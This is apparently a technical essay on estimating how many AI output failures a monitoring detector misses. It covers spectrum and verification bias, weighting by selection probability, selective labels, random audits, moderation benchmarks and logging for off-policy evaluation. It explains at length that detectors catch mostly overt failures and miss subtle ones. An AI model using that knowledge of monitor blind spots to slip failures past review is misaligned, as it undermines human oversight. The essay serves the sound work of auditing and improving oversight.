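The failures a detector finds are mostly of the kinds it is good at finding. Medical researchers call the resulting error "spectrum bias". It occurs when a study's mix of cases differs from the population's and the test works better on some kinds of case than on others. The dataset selected by flag has this problem. The team reviewed half of the month's flagged transcripts and 1% of the rest, and found 510 failures, of which 451 were overt and 500 had been flagged.

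| | Overt failures | Subtle failures | Overt share | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole month | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Sample without weights | 451 | 59 | 88% | 98% |
| Sample weighted by label | 1,769 | 231 | 88% | 98% |
| Sample weighted by flag | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

Weighting by label gives every failure the same weight, 2,000 / 510 or about 3.9. This brings the failure count up to the true 2,000, so the result looks corrected, but the proportions among the failures stay the same. Weighting by the flag counts each flagged failure twice and each unflagged one 100 times. The 450 flagged overt failures and the single unflagged one then add up to 1,000, as do the 50 flagged and nine unflagged subtle failures. With these weights, the team can get the right recall without knowing which failures are subtle.

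The bias also affects comparisons between detectors. Suppose a second detector catches 40% of overt failures and 80% of subtle ones, whether or not the old detector flagged them. Its recall over the month is 60%, ten percentage points higher than the old detector's. On the 510 failures in the sample, its recall would be about 45%, compared with 98% for the old one.

### The spectrum of disease

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can seem better than it is unless the study includes a broad enough spectrum of patients, both with and without the disease, a problem later called "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's performance normally varies between groups. On that view, if a detector catches 90% of overt failures and 10% of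 subtle ones, its overall recall depends on the mix of the two. The bias comes from reporting its recall on one mix as if it applied to another.

One test that Ransohoff and Feinstein discussed measures carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein in the blood. It raised early hopes for detecting cancer and then disappointed. A more recent study, *A novel multiplex-protein array for serum diagnostics of colon cancer*, shows how much the stage of disease can matter. A test combining CEA with a second marker detected 93% of stage IV cancers but only 21% of stage I cancers, in small groups of 15 and 19 patients. At those rates, a study with 80% of patients at stage IV and 20% at stage I would report a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 79%. With the proportions reversed, it would report 35%.

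Usher-Smith and colleagues explain why a test looks more accurate when it is evaluated on advanced cases. Many diseases are defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity, such as blood sugar, and tests measure that quantity with some error. Patients close to the threshold are the easiest to misclassify, so a test makes fewer mistakes on severely ill patients, who are far from it.

They also show that correcting for prevalence is not enough. In their hypothetical example, a doctor reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. One compared hospital patients who had the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) of 97%. The other tested the general population and found 72% and 92%. About 10% of the doctor's patients with symptoms have the infection. At that prevalence,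 a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures and 50% using the second's. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, but the first takes its sensitivity and specificity from the wrong kind of patient.

### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

A related error, verification bias, arises when doctors give the reference examination mainly to patients who test positive. They often have good reasons for this. A surgeon cannot biopsy a spot that the scan did not show, and some examinations are too dangerous for low-risk patients (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*). A review cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found this bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

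Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, derives it from Bayes' rule. Write d = 1 for a positive test, or in the running example a flag, and d = 0 for a negative one. Then

recall = P(d = 1 | y = 1) = P(y = 1 | d = 1) · P(d = 1) / [P(y = 1 | d = 1) · P(d = 1) + P(y = 1 | d = 0) · P(d = 0)].

The logs give P(d) for all transcripts. The failure rates P(y = 1 | d) have to come from the reviewed ones, so the method assumes that reviewers chose at random among transcripts with the same flag:

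P(y = 1 | d) = P(y = 1 | d, s = 1).

Suppose the detector flagged n₁ transcripts, and the team reviewed m₁ of them and found f₁ failures. The estimated number of flagged failures is then

(f₁ / m₁) · n₁ = f₁ · (n₁ / m₁).

The left side applies the failure rate among reviewed flagged transcripts to all flagged ones, as Begg and Greenes did. The right side weights each failure found by n₁ / m₁, which is one divided by the share of flagged transcripts reviewed. The same step works for the unflagged transcripts, so the Begg–Greenes correction is weighting by flag. With the month's numbers, the weights are again 2 and 100, and recall is 50%.

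Verification bias also inflates the false-positive rate, and the same weights correct it. The detector flagged 4,990 of the sample's 14,870 harmless transcripts, or 34%. After weighting, the rate is 1%.

When the chance of review varies with a score, each transcript needs its own selection probability π. Alonzo describes estimators that combine such weights with a model's predicted chance of failure, ρ. Each transcript then contributes

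ρ + (s / π) · (y − ρ)

to the estimated number of failures. A transcript that nobody reviewed contributes only its prediction, and each reviewed transcript also corrects the prediction by its weighted error. In large samples the estimate is right if either the probabilities or the predictions are right, so statisticians call it doubly robust. A team that recorded π can therefore use even a mediocre model without introducing bias.

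### One study before and after correction

Alonzo applies the correction to a 2005 study by Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues, who gave 487 emergency patients with chest pain a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under exertion. Only 78 then had angiography, the reference examination for coronary artery disease.

| Scan result | Patients | Had angiography | Had the disease | Weight | Estimated with the disease |
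|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 50 | 43 | 1.6 | 69 |
| Negative | 407 | 28 | 15 | 14.5 | 218 |

The scan was positive in 43 of the 58 patients with confirmed disease, a sensitivity of 74.1%. After correction, the sensitivity falls to 24.0% and the specificity rises from 65.0% to 94.4%.

Whether 24% is the true figure depends on why those 28 patients with negative scans had angiography. If their doctors sent the ones who worried them for other reasons, the 28 were sicker than the other 379 and the correction went too far. This would be non-ignorable selection, meaning selection that still depends on the label after accounting for everything recorded.

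Alonzo describes an extension by Zhou that handles this case if the researcher can say how much more likely a diseased patient was to be examined than a healthy one with the same scan result. If the ratio is three among patients with negative scans, the odds of disease in that group fall from 15/13 to 5/13, the estimated number of missed cases drops from 218 to 113, and the estimated sensitivity is 38%. The researcher cannot determine the ratio from the data. But the uncorrected result cannot be right, because no way of assigning disease to the 409 unexamined patients gives both a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 65.0%.

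A team that draws its audit sample at random avoids this problem, because it knows that the ratio is one.

### The correction depends on a few missed cases

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that a few biopsy results can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. In their example, 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. The correction lowers the sensitivity from 91% to 57%. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% if they had found one and 100% if they had found none.

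The same weakness appears in published work. A 2004 study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the reference examination found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. By contrast, a heart study with 32 missed cases reported 65%, and finding 25 or 40 would have changed that only to 68% or 62%.

Which cases are reviewed can matter more than how many. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 people and checked how often the corrected 95% confidence interval for the test's AUC contained the true value. It did so only 67% of the time when the studies verified 60% of people but almost nobody in the bottom 40% of test scores. When the studies verified only 10% of people, spread fairly evenly over the scores, the interval contained the true value 93% of the time.

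The team's audit sample of 9,890 transcripts contains ten failures, a count with a 95% interval of about 4.8 to 18.4. Even if the number of flagged failures is exactly right, the month's recall could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 68%, which is a wide range but excludes 98%.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses an extreme case, a prostate screening study of 403 men. All three screening tests were negative for 221 of them, and only one of those 221 had a biopsy, because software had spotted a lesion. Correction raised the specificity of every test and changed the sensitivities little. The stable sensitivities are weak evidence that they are accurate, since one man, not chosen at random, had to represent the other 220. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to examine a random share of the people who test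 negative. If unflagged outputs have no chance of review, the correction cannot be calculated.

Reviewers must also check flagged and unflagged transcripts with equal care. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a test for elbow fractures in which patients with positive results were due an X-ray and those with negative results a follow-up telephone call. Some patients with negative results had X-rays anyway. When the analysis used only the X-rays and corrected for the missing ones, the estimated chance that a negative result was right fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. An AI developer would repeat the mistake of unequal checking by giving flagged transcripts to experts and the audit sample to a hurried reader. If that reader missed five of the ten failures in the sample, the estimated recall would rise from 50% to 67%.

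### ModerationBench

A recent benchmark makes it possible to compare scores on flagged failures with scores on failures from a random sample. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, built ModerationBench from 4,000 posts on the social network Bluesky. The posts are people's, not a model's outputs, but the detectors include current AI models. Members of the team labelled every post by hand as safe or unsafe under Bluesky's rules. The benchmark has four subsets of 1,000 posts each:

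- random posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe
- posts that Bluesky had already flagged, balanced across nine types of violation, of which 83.7% were unsafe
- unflagged posts that most resembled the flagged ones, of which 34.6% were unsafe
- posts from verified organisations, none of which were unsafe

The table gives the recall of several detectors on the three subsets that contain unsafe posts. All the detectors except Bluesky's own system are AI models that received Bluesky's policy as instructions. Llama Guard and Shieldstral are specialised safety models.

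| Detector | Random posts | Unflagged but similar | Already flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5 | 62% | 84% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 87% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 86% | 98% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50% | 52% | 61% |
| Shieldstral | 96% | 96% | 97% |

Bluesky's scores of 100% and 0% result from how Majumdar and colleagues chose the subsets, so they don't measure how well the system works. Only the random posts can show its recall, and few of them are violations. The recalls on that subset are all consistent with 24 unsafe posts, three of which Bluesky had flagged. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 32% for Bluesky's recall. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of random posts that Bluesky flagged, 0.6% in one table and 0.3% in another. The recall of 12% fits the lower figure, and the higher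 one would imply about 22%.

The results for the other models are more surprising because these models had no part in selecting the flagged posts. Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 all did 30 to 40 points better on flagged violations than on random ones. Gemma 4's 67% has an interval of about 45% to 84%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Violations that are easy for one detector generally seem to be easy for others too. Part of the difference may come from the mix of violations, since the flagged subset, unlike ordinary traffic, contains equal numbers of each type.

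Llama Guard's gap is small enough to be due to chance. Shieldstral has almost no gap, but it flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct.

Searching posts that resemble known violations is a sensible way to find missed ones, but it does not measure how many Bluesky missed. The 34.6% is the unsafe share of posts picked for that resemblance, and the posts cannot be weighted because their selection probabilities are unknown. The method is also likely to overlook violations unlike any Bluesky has flagged before, which may be why the four general-purpose models scored higher on this subset than on random posts.

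### Retraining a detector on its own catches

Spectrum bias can build up if a team trains each new detector on what the last one caught. Suppose the team reviews all the flagged transcripts and uses the 1,000 failures it finds, 900 overt and 100 subtle, to train the next version. It also needs harmless examples, and unflagged traffic is an easy source because 99.9% of it is harmless. But that traffic also contains the other 900 subtle failures. If the team used all of it, nine in ten subtle failures would be labeled harmless in the training data, compared with one in ten overt ones. A model that fitted these labels perfectly would miss the same failures as the old detector.

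Taking harmless examples only from reviewed transcripts avoids the wrong labels, but the new detector still trains on nine times as many overt failures as subtle ones. Suppose retraining raises recall on overt failures from 90% to 98% and leaves recall on subtle ones at 10%. The detector now catches 1,080 failures a month instead of 1,000, so the team sees progress. But overall recall has risen only from 50% to 54%, and 900 of the 920 failures it still misses are subtle. The next round of training data will contain 980 overt failures and again 100 subtle ones.

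These figures are hypothetical, and real detectors may do better. If overt and subtle failures share features, training on the overt ones could improve recall on both. The nine subtle failures in the audit sample would also help, though they are not much to learn from, even with a weight of 100 each. A team that wants a detector for subtle failures needs to find more of them without relying on the detector.

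Evaluation can hide the problem. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) note that a model may well perform better on the kinds of case whose labels people tend to observe, because it saw more of them in training. They simulated a model with a true sensitivity of 75%. Selecting by label left the measured sensitivity at 75%, but selecting mostly easy cases raised it to 85% and selecting mostly hard ones lowered it to 63%. Weighting by the known selection probabilities gave 75% every time.

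Corbin and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that makes a good model look bad. Their hospital models predicted which laboratory tests would have unsurprising results, so that doctors could skip them. A skipped test has no result, so the easy cases disappear from the records. In simulations, the models' measured AUC fell by up to 20% although the models had not changed. Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small random share of the alerts and giving more weight to the tests that doctors then order. If the share is 5%, each of these tests gets a weight of 20. The withheld alerts serve the same purpose as an audit sample, and in the simulations this method recovered the models' true performance.

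### Questions that flagged failures can answer

Flagged failures are good evidence about flagged cases. Alonzo gives an example in which doctors verify every positive test and 10% of the negative ones. The apparent sensitivity is 98%, while the true sensitivity is 80%, but the chance that a positive result is correct is 47% whether or not the other negatives are verified. In the running example, the 9.1% failure rate among flagged transcripts likewise needed no weighting.

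The same applies to triage. Suppose the team wants a cheaper model to clear harmless transcripts from the review queue before people read them. Its target population is the 10,980 flagged transcripts, and the reviewed half is a random sample of them. If the model clears 25 of the 500 failures in that half, its error rate is 5%, give or take two percentage points. An audit of unflagged transcripts would not improve this estimate.

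De Groot and colleagues point out that this holds only if the test result alone determined who was verified. That condition isn't met if reviewers start with the highest-scoring flagged transcripts and never finish the queue. The 5% also applies only to flagged failures. With the triage model in place, 950 of the month's 2,000 failures (47.5%) would reach a reviewer through the queue.

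## When unflagged outputs are never reviewed

The simplest rule for a review queue is to read everything the detector flags and nothing else. In the example month, a team that follows this rule reads 10,980 transcripts and finds 1,000 failures. The other 989,020 transcripts have a selection probability of zero, so their weight, one divided by that probability, is undefined. Every reviewed transcript has a weight of 1, so weighted estimates equal unweighted ones.

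The two standard estimators now give very different failure rates. Horvitz–Thompson divides the 1,000 failures by all one million transcripts and gives 0.1%, half the true rate. Hájek divides them by the sum of the weights, 10,980, and gives 9.1%, which is the rate among flagged transcripts. Weights that add up to only 10,980 in a population of a million are a sign that part of the population is missing.

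Recall is 1,000 divided by the sum of 1,000 and the number of missed failures, and the dataset contains no information about that number. Statisticians say that recall is *not identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would be consistent with many different values of recall.

The team still knows the detector's precision, 9.1%. It can also compare detectors whose flags all fall among the reviewed transcripts, because their recalls share the same unknown denominator. If a stricter threshold kept only the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts, which contain 400 failures, its recall would be 40% of the current recall. But the team cannot tell how many more failures a looser threshold would catch.

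### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues studied this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge grants release, so the judge's decision determines which outcomes the court observes. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

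Judges also act on things that no record contains, such as how a defendant behaves in court. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, show that standard corrections can fail even without such hidden variables. Those corrections also need positivity, and the cases that people find easiest to decide may never receive a label. For example, people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for bail. A model trained on released defendants will still give them a risk score, but only by extrapolating from other people.

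Reviewing only flagged transcripts creates the same problem. Even if x includes everything the detector read, leaving no hidden variable, the dataset gives the right failure rate only for the kinds of input the detector flags, and no rate for the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using expert judgement to fill in missing labels. They train a model to predict the chance that a human decision will reveal the outcome. Where that chance is close to zero, they use the humans' prediction as the label, and they weight the remaining cases as usual.

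They tested this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within two years, which was known only for referrals that call workers chose to investigate. On the real data, the extra labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because few dismissals were predictable with high confidence. The researchers also simulated labels in which every dismissed case was harmless. A model trained only on investigated cases then performed poorly on the dismissed ones, and this could not be detected from its results on the investigated cases.

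The method assumes that experts who consistently agree are usually right, which is reasonable if several knowledgeable people would each dismiss a case. A detector with a fixed threshold also treats similar transcripts consistently, whether or not it is right. Accepting its verdicts as labels would count all 1,000 missed failures as harmless and put recall at 100%.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called *contraction*, which compares an algorithm with human judges by using differences in how many defendants the judges release.

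1. Check that the court assigns cases to judges at random, so that their caseloads are alike.
2. Take the most lenient judge, who releases 900 defendants.
3. Rank those 900 by the algorithm's risk score.
4. To compare the algorithm with a stricter judge who releases 600, remove the 300 defendants with the highest scores.
5. Count how many of the remaining 600 failed to return, and divide by 1,000.

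If 60 of the 600 failed to return, the algorithm's failure rate is 6% of all 1,000 defendants. If 90 of the stricter judge's 600 failed to return, that judge's rate is 9%, so the algorithm would have done better while releasing the same number of people.

Contraction uses only observed outcomes, but it cannot evaluate release rates above 90%, and it assumes that the algorithm would have jailed the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method a heuristic. The paper also describes studies that use judge assignment more formally, as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects whether a label is observed but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

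In monitoring, a flag reveals the outcome, as release does in court, so the detector that flags the most corresponds to the most lenient judge. Reviewers of differing strictness don't correspond to the judges, because their strictness affects which labels they give, not which transcripts get labelled. Triage staff who decide which transcripts to pass on for trusted review would fit better, provided they receive transcripts at random.

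A team can compare a new detector with its current one if it assigns transcripts at random to detectors that flag at different rates. Suppose it sends a random 100,000 transcripts, containing 200 failures, to a detector with a low threshold. This detector flags 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers find 150 failures among them. The new detector then ranks those 10,000, and its top 1,098 contain 120 failures. The current detector would flag about 1,098 transcripts in a group of 100,000 and catch 100 failures, so the new one appears to catch more for the same amount of reading.

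The team can also check the weak step in contraction by scoring all 100,000 transcripts with the new detector, which requires no reviewing. If any of the 1,098 highest-scoring transcripts are outside the reviewed 10,000, their labels are unknown and the comparison is less certain.

This experiment gives only an upper bound on recall. The slice holds at least 150 failures, so the current detector's recall is at most about 67%, but nobody has read the other 90,000 transcripts, which may hold more. Lowering the threshold further would leave fewer transcripts unread. Flagging every transcript in a small random slice would amount to a random audit.

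### Worst-case bounds

If none of the unseen transcripts are failures, the month's failure rate is 0.1% and recall is 100%. If all of them are, the failure rate is 99.0% and recall is 0.1%. Without an audit, the team can't tell where between these extremes the true values lie.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. They similarly find that if selection could have worked in any way, the data give only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, they assume that selection depends only on recorded features and that every kind of case has at least some fixed, positive probability of being selected.

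The team can narrow the range by assuming that unflagged transcripts fail no more often than flagged ones. At most 9.1% of unflagged transcripts would then be failures, which still allows about 90,000 missed failures and a recall as low as 1.1%.

Knowing the overall failure rate would help far more. In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) use this kind of information to predict breast cancer in younger women. In their data, 51% of the women had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. From these figures alone, the rate among the untested women could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. But published statistics suggested a rate of 2% for the whole group, which implies about 1% among the untested.

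A team that knew its failure rate was 0.2% would likewise expect 2,000 failures in one million outputs. If it had found 1,000, it could subtract them from the total to get 1,000 missed failures and a recall of 50%. But there are no national statistics on AI failures. The production rates that Williams and colleagues reported came from labelling a sample of ordinary traffic.

### What a small audit adds

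Suppose the team reads 2,000 random unflagged transcripts and finds no failures. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts are failures, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^2,000 ≈ e^(−2,000p).

This chance falls to 5% when 2,000p is about 3, so the 95% upper limit for p is 3 / 2,000, or 0.15% (the rule of three). Among 989,020 transcripts, that allows up to 1,484 missed failures, so recall may be as low as 1,000 / 2,484, or 40%. A clean audit therefore raises the lower bound on recall from 0.1% to 40%, but it doesn't show that the detector is good.

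In the example month, the team should expect an audit of this size to find two failures, so the chance of finding none is only about 13%. The table shows how precisely the team would know recall if audits of different sizes found about the expected number of failures.

| Unflagged transcripts read | Failures found | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | None | 0.1% to 100% (worst-case bounds) |
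| 2,000 | 2 | 50% | 22% to 89% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50% | 35% to 68% |
| 50,000 | 51 | 50% | 43% to 57% |

These intervals require a random sample, not the unflagged transcripts that look most suspicious.

### Bluesky's moderation

In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) measured what Bluesky's deployed system leaves unflagged. They judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful and 1,000 random posts from 2025. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the labelled posts. Among the random posts, they found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled six of these, a recall of 22%. Because there were so few harmful posts, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 9% to 42%.

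Some of the same people worked on this audit and ModerationBench, and the shares of unsafe posts match exactly, so the two probably use the same posts. The 22% recall is consistent with the higher of the ModerationBench paper's two figures for the share of random posts that Bluesky flagged.

Even precision needs a correction for selection. Singh and colleagues took equal numbers of posts from nine categories of harm, although about 70% of the labels they collected were for pornography. They agreed with Bluesky on all the pornography posts they checked but on only 51% of the rude posts. Weighting each category by its number of labels raises precision to about 95%. Recall can't be estimated from the labelled posts, however they are weighted, and depends entirely on the random sample.

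Of the 27 harmful posts, 17 belonged to categories that mostly rely on human moderators, who usually see only posts that someone has reported or a system has surfaced. Bluesky had caught none of these. The other 10 belonged to categories that it labels automatically, such as nudity, and it had caught six of them.

To study harmful posts that the automatic system missed, Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled images and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They ran a reconstruction of Bluesky's system on these lookalikes, read the 289 that it did not flag, and found that 36 were harmful. In 22 of these, a relevant score fell just below the threshold. The other 14 scored high on categories that Bluesky's rules ignore. Singh and colleagues call 10.7% (36 of 336) a lower bound on the loss of recall, but they divided by the number of lookalikes, whereas recall is measured over harmful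 posts only.

### A gate that flagged nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), who work for the company Lumivate, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate passed or failed each test conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A team that read only failed conversations would have missed all 23.

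The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded rule. A language model also judged the quality of each conversation, but the gate ignored its verdicts. In a set of 220 conversations, this judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. The zero recall is therefore mostly evidence of a flaw in the gate's design and does not show that language models cannot recognise such defects.

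When the gate flags nothing, the formula that corrects the flag rate to estimate the failure rate returns zero or a negative number, whatever the true failure rate is. The rule of three limits only the flag rate, not the share of conversations with defects. No flags in 100 conversations means that the gate probably flags less than about 4% of conversations. Zhang and colleagues wrongly list this 4% limit under the gate's recall. The relevant count for recall is zero flags among 23 known defects, which gives an upper limit of about 13%.

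The exact figures may not hold for real customers. Zhang and colleagues generated the conversations automatically and included extra examples of the kinds that the gate handles worst. The count of 23 also relies on a single analyst.

Human reviewers miss defects too. When two people independently read 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. If the readers in an audit recognise only half of all failures, finding none in 2,000 transcripts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% instead of 0.15%, and the detector's recall may be as low as 25%.

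### A ceiling from known misses

A team without an audit may still know of some failures that its detector missed, for instance because users reported them. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, use such cases to put an upper limit on recall in content moderation. Write T for the number of violations that a platform correctly removed and C for the number of confirmed misses. The confirmed misses are only some of all misses, so

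recall ≤ T / (T + C).

The limit is valid no matter who reports misses or how rarely they do, but a low reporting rate makes it looser. If a share δ of the confirmed misses are not genuine, (1 − δ) · C replaces C in the limit.

Rearranging the formula shows that 95% recall is impossible once C exceeds T · 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3% of T. Agarwal and colleagues state the rule as 5.3% of all removals, which is close enough when nearly every removal is correct. It would be wrong for the example detector, because 91% of its flags are false alarms. With 1,000 confirmed failures, 53 known misses are enough to rule out 95% recall, but applying the percentage to all flags would put the threshold at 578.

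With 60 known misses, recall is at most 94.3%. This conclusion survives as long as no more than about 12% of the 60 turn out not to be genuine. It also needs several other conditions:

- Each miss must belong to the month and system in question, and the team must count it only once.
- Reviewers must have judged it by the same standard and on the same evidence as the original output.
- T must include every failure caught by any part of the system that the claim covers.

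The last condition is easy to violate. For example, if the claim covers all of the team's monitoring and a keyword filter caught another 500 failures, the correct ceiling is 1,500 / 1,560, or 96.2%. The team would then have been wrong to report that it missed its target.

The paper by Agarwal and colleagues at Meta is purely theoretical, so it provides no evidence of how often the test would reveal a problem. They stress that a result below the 5.3% line does not show that recall is high. If users report nothing, the ceiling stays at 100%, and users are least likely to notice subtle failures.

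They also reject capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two ways of finding cases. Suppose a second detector catches 80% of overt failures and 10% of subtle ones, independently of the first within each kind. It finds 900 failures, including 730 of the 1,000 that the first detector found. The usual estimate of the total is 1,000 × 900 / 730, or about 1,230, which implies a recall of 81% for the first detector. The true total is 2,000. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the two detectors catch failures independently, but both mostly catch the overt ones.

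### What an audit costs

Random audits find few failures for the amount of reading they require. The review queue yields one failure for every 11 transcripts read, and the audit yields one for every 989. If the team makes time to audit 2,000 transcripts by reading 2,000 fewer flagged ones, it misses about 182 failures in the queue to find about two in the audit.

Those two failures are the team's only direct evidence about the 989,020 transcripts it otherwise never reads. Whether the audit is worth the effort depends on what the team wants to claim. If it only wants to count the failures in its queue or measure precision, it needs no audit. To find out whether the detector misses a few failures or most of them, the team can start by reading 2,000 unflagged transcripts, though 10,000 would give a much clearer answer. To show that recall is at least 95%, it would have to read about 56,000 unflagged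 transcripts without finding any failures.

A model could read the audit sample first and pass on only suspicious transcripts. This would save most of the labour, but failures the model doesn't recognise would again have no chance of review. It is safer to have people read a smaller sample in full, even though each failure they find will carry a large weight and make the estimate less stable. The team also has to record the audit rate, which determines that weight.

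## Recording selection probabilities at the time of selection

Selection probabilities are much easier to record during selection than to work out later. Engineers of recommendation and advertising systems have long needed the same records for off-policy evaluation, which uses the log of one decision rule, called a policy, to estimate how well a different policy would have done.

### Off-policy evaluation

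A news site picks an article for each visitor and sees whether the visitor clicks. It never learns whether the same visitor would have clicked on something else. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft system, the Decision Service, that makes such choices for the MSN homepage and other sites. It randomises some of its choices and logs four things each time: the context x (what the site knows about the visitor and the articles), the action a (the article it showed), the reward r (1 for a click) and the probability p with which it chose that article. The estimated click rate of a new policy over N visits is then

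(1/N) · Σ r / p,

where the sum covers only the visits on which the new policy would have picked the article that the site showed. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator again, with p as the selection probability.

In review, the context is the transcript and everything on record about it, the action is sending it to a reviewer, and the reward is finding a failure. Review is harder because the team learns nothing from a transcript it doesn't send, whereas a news site gets some feedback from every visit.

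Suppose the team reviewed half of the month's flagged transcripts and 1% of the rest, and later builds the detector that catches 40% of overt failures and 80% of subtle ones. Run on the old sample, the new detector flags about 220 of the 500 failures that carried the old flag, and on average 7.6 of the ten from the audit. Weighting these counts by 2 and 100 gives 440 + 760 = 1,200 failures, the number the new detector would have caught in the whole month. The team can make this estimate without reading more transcripts, even though it built the detector after drawing the sample.

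The same log can be used to evaluate any number of candidate detectors. An A/B test, the usual alternative, runs each candidate on its own share of the traffic, so every added candidate requires more traffic. According to Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, a randomised log with as much data as 21 A/B tests would require is enough to evaluate a billion policies. That figure is a theoretical guarantee that assumes the traffic stays the same.

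The approach developed in advertising. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Bottou, Peters and colleagues used causal inference to predict the effects of changes to the search engine Bing's ad placement system. Researchers can also test their methods on public logs. The advertising company Criteo helped create the log used in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), and the Open Bandit Dataset, from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO, includes the probability of each recommendation.

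### Why a fixed threshold needs added randomness

If a team reviews every item that scores above 0.5 and nothing else, even a perfect log of the selection probabilities adds very little. Each probability is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the log still supports comparisons only with stricter thresholds.

One of the Decision Service's applications had the same one-sided data. When a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud stopped responding, the existing rule always waited ten minutes before moving its work elsewhere. The records therefore showed what would have happened with any shorter wait, and the developers estimated that a better rule would cut wasted time by 19%. But when a new rule moves the work immediately, the records no longer show how long the machine would have taken to recover. Further comparisons then require randomisation and logged probabilities.

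The simplest way to add randomness is a method called *epsilon-greedy*. With a small probability ε₀ the system picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it follows its normal rule. A review team that set ε₀ to 2% would obey the threshold 98% of the time and toss a coin the other 2%. Flagged transcripts would then have a 99% chance of review and unflagged ones a 1% chance. (MSN used an ε₀ of 33%, which is affordable when the cost of a random choice is a slightly less interesting article.)

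Reading every flagged transcript and a random 1% of the others works just as well, because the team needs randomness only where the chance of review would otherwise be zero. The smallest selection probability, ε, limits precision. In Agarwal, Bird and colleagues' guarantee, the width of the confidence interval is proportional to 1/√(εN), so cutting the audit rate from 1% to 0.25% doubles the width.

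Some detectors, such as certain model-based judges, already have some randomness in their flags, but the team still needs an audit. The team would have to run the judge many times on each transcript to estimate the probability of a flag, and a transcript flagged in none of 20 runs could have a probability of zero or 5%. Drawing a separate random number takes less compute and gives a probability that the team knows exactly.

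### What to record

For a review queue, the Decision Service's four items expand into a longer list.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Selection probability, covering every stage | It determines the weight |
| Detector's score at the time | A later run can give a different score |
| Detector version, including any prompt | The same score can mean different things in two versions |
| Threshold in force | It decides which scores led to a flag |
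| Rule that sent the transcript to review | The detector, a keyword filter, the random audit and a colleague's request all have different selection rates |
| Duplicates removed | One reviewed transcript may represent many others |
| Reviewer capacity and the number actually read | A full queue lowers the real chance of review |
| Counts of outputs not selected, by group | They give the population size and make it possible to check the weights |
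| Random seed | It lets the team repeat the draw |

The detector version and original score matter because recomputing them later can give the wrong weights. For example, if the team reruns its new detector on the old sample and bases the weights on the new flags, the detector will miss about 280 of the 500 failures that carried the old flag. Each of these had a 50% chance of review, so its weight should be 2, but it would now be 100. The estimated number of failures would rise from 2,000 to almost 29,000.

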